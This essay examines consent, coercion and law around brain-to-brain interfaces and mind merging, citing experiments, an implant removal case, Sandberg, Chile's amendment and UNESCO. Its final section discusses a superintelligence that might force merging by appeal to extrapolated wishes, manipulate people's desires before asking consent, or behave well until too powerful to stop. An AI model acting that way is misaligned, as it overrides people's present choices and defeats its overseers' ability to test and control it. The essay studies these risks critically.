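Consent to a brain-to-brain link is hard to establish if the link itself can make a person want to be linked. Lyreskog and colleagues point out that brain-to-brain interfaces may create new desires or intentions in a person, and that it may be unclear where these came from.

Today's experiments are much simpler. In one called BrainNet, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to turn a falling block. A computer read their decisions from their brain signals and sent them to a third person, who could not see the screen, by stimulating the visual part of her brain with magnetic pulses. She made the final decision, knowing that she was receiving advice and could ignore it.

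An experiment with monkeys is more troubling because, as Lyreskog and colleagues describe it, the animals worked together without knowing that the others existed. Three monkeys used their brain signals to move a marker in three dimensions, but each could control only two of the dimensions. They succeeded as a group, and all three got a treat when the marker reached the right place. Lyreskog adds in *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us* that people in such a network might not know whether they were working with a person or a computer. So someone could contribute to a collective's decisions without having had a chance to refuse.

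*When two become one* describes a more intimate hypothetical case. Sarah and her partner wear devices that can stimulate each other's brains. Whenever she begins to question the relationship, he secretly uses his to make her feel more attached and less inclined to take risks. She thinks her feelings have changed naturally. This kind of abuse might be easier to prove than ordinary coercive control, which often leaves no record, because the law could require the software to log every use and warn her of unauthorised ones. These safeguards would help against a partner unless he could hack the software, but not against a collective or a superintelligence that ran it.

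*When two become one* says that nobody should have to share their experiences with another person, so someone who wants to "divorce" a merged partner would normally have a good case, though the partner's interests would count too. This is much less clear if the person who wants to leave exists only some of the time. For example, a couple might live as one mind but separate into two people for a few hours each week. The merged mind might want antidepressants, while the two people, when separate, do not. The paper treats this as a conflict between three individuals and does not say whose wishes should prevail. The couple might also disagree about staying merged, and the merged mind, which exists for most of the week, would have a say in its own survival.

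People could try to settle such matters beforehand by signing an advance directive, a document that tells doctors what to do if the signer can no longer decide. A woman might ask doctors to disconnect her if the merger changed her deepest values, but after such a change she might no longer want to be disconnected. The paper compares her to a hypothetical patient with Parkinson's disease who asks that treatment preserve her personality. Brain stimulation controls the patient's tremors but makes her more impulsive, and when doctors offer to reverse the change, she refuses because she likes her new self. Directives are badly suited to this kind of case because, to follow hers, doctors would have to overrule the patient as she is now, and she is the only person they can consult.

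A link that ended regularly, as the group-minds of Stapledon's Last Men do, would avoid some of this. But people might still feel pressure to renew it, and it would not help with irreversible mergers.

### A patient who wanted to keep her implant

A person can also suffer when others take away a device she has come to regard as part of herself. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook describe a woman with severe epilepsy who joined an Australian trial of a brain implant. It monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, in time for her to take medicine. She became far more confident and felt that she and the device had become one. Then the company that made it ran out of money. She and her husband tried to buy the implant, but surgeons removed it, and she grieved for it afterwards. Gilbert and his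 colleagues argue that removing such a device may violate a patient's human rights.

This is one woman's account of a warning device that did not contain another mind, but it counts against a rule that rescuers should always restore the earlier person. Picard wanted his crew to free him from the Borg, but someone who had lived happily in a merged mind for twenty years might experience the same rescue as an assault, even if she had not agreed to join. Her rescuers would have to decide whether her wish to stay was her own or one the collective had given her, and after twenty years there might be no clear difference.

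### A right to change and a right to refuse

Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, proposed a right that covers both kinds of force. Under it, people could modify themselves as they wished, and nobody could make them change. He derived this right from older ones, arguing that a person is not free if others control her body, and that because thought depends on the brain, freedom of thought requires freedom over what happens in the brain.

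Sandberg thought that a right to refuse alteration would last longer if it came with a right to change oneself. People may support a ban on an alarming procedure, but their support fades as the procedure becomes familiar, even if the danger of abuse remains. A right that people also use for improvements they want would keep its supporters.

Sandberg illustrated the danger with a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, some of whom have made their disability part of who they are. Banning compulsory treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce those who refused as irresponsible and a waste of public funds. A government that wanted its citizens to merge could treat people who refused the same way. Sandberg argued that governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of medicine, because one bad decision at the centre affects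 a whole society.

This is a good principle for a government willing to respect it, but it leaves large gaps. It is a negative right, so it forbids interference without obliging anyone to help. An upload who refused to merge would have no claim to a job or to a computer to run on. Sandberg also limited his argument to informed, consenting adults, and he set aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a special case, though a clever coercer would make those changes first because the victim would then consent to the rest.

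Copying is another gap in the right to one's own body. If someone stole a copy of an upload and merged it with a collective, the original would be unchanged and her body untouched. The copy would have been forced into the collective, but the right was not designed to protect a person created by the theft.

### Laws on the brain

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and it requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

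The Supreme Court applied this in August 2023 to Emotiv, a US company that sells headsets for recording the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had used one and complained about how the company stored his data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete it. The ruling shows that such a law can bind a foreign company that sells to the public, at least if it has customers in the country and a reputation to protect. But the case concerned stored recordings, and a law that protects brain data may do little to stop someone from using a device to alter a person's brain activity.

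In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They asked governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and advised against using the technology on children for non-medical purposes. The recommendation is not binding by itself, but it may influence national laws.

A law against merging or altering people by force would be weakest against the government that passed it. Constitutions restrain rulers only while judges, officials and soldiers are willing to enforce them, and a government that could alter minds would have good reason to start with theirs. Independent courts and foreign inspectors would therefore have to act early, while people in office could still object.

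### What would have to be built into a superintelligence?

Courts can restrain companies and governments because both depend on people who can be fined, dismissed or imprisoned. A superintelligence that nobody could switch off would respect people's right to refuse merging or alteration only if its designers had built it to do so.

Yudkowsky proposed building an AI to follow humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands over box A has not really given Fred what he wanted.

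But someone who wants to merge Fred by force could reason the same way, and say that Fred would agree if he understood how good merging was. Yudkowsky saw this danger between humans, and wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But he did not think the same precautions suited a superintelligence, which could predict Fred's future wishes far better than a friend could. He also thought that a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it anyway would hardly be better than a murderer, so Fred's decision would not always be final.

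The proposal includes some protection. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require much more agreement before steering humanity into one specific future than before preventing something, and to "listen carefully for 'no'". The AI would give predictions about people's distant future selves little weight as a reason to act, and more weight as a reason not to. Merging everyone is a very specific future, so it should require overwhelming agreement. A strong, settled objection from 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference among 60%. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would suspend itself or call a programmer.

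That would protect a large and determined minority, but it would not give each person a veto. The emphasis on preventing regret could also lead the AI to stop a couple who wanted to merge. And because the AI would consider what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", it might conclude that humanity would eventually choose to merge, even if hardly anyone alive wanted to.

Nobody knows how to build such a system. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who tried to do it with ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The AI might need a complete readout of each person's brain, the kind of access that mental privacy laws are meant to prevent. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that human values may not converge, and that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

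A simpler rule would forbid the AI to merge or alter anyone without that person's present, informed consent. This would have stopped both Williamson's robots and the Superhappies. The rule would have to forbid manipulation too, or the AI could change people's wishes before asking for their consent. Carroll and his colleagues' comparison suggests that manipulation is hard to separate from acceptable influence. The AI would also need instructions for when a government or another AI used force, because its own restraint would not protect people from others.

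Laws could still apply while a superintelligence was being developed. A government could bar a company from training one until the company had shown that the system would accept a person's refusal to be merged or altered. Chile's amendment and UNESCO's recommendation set no such condition. Inspectors would also need a test that an AI could not pass just by behaving well until it was too powerful to stop.
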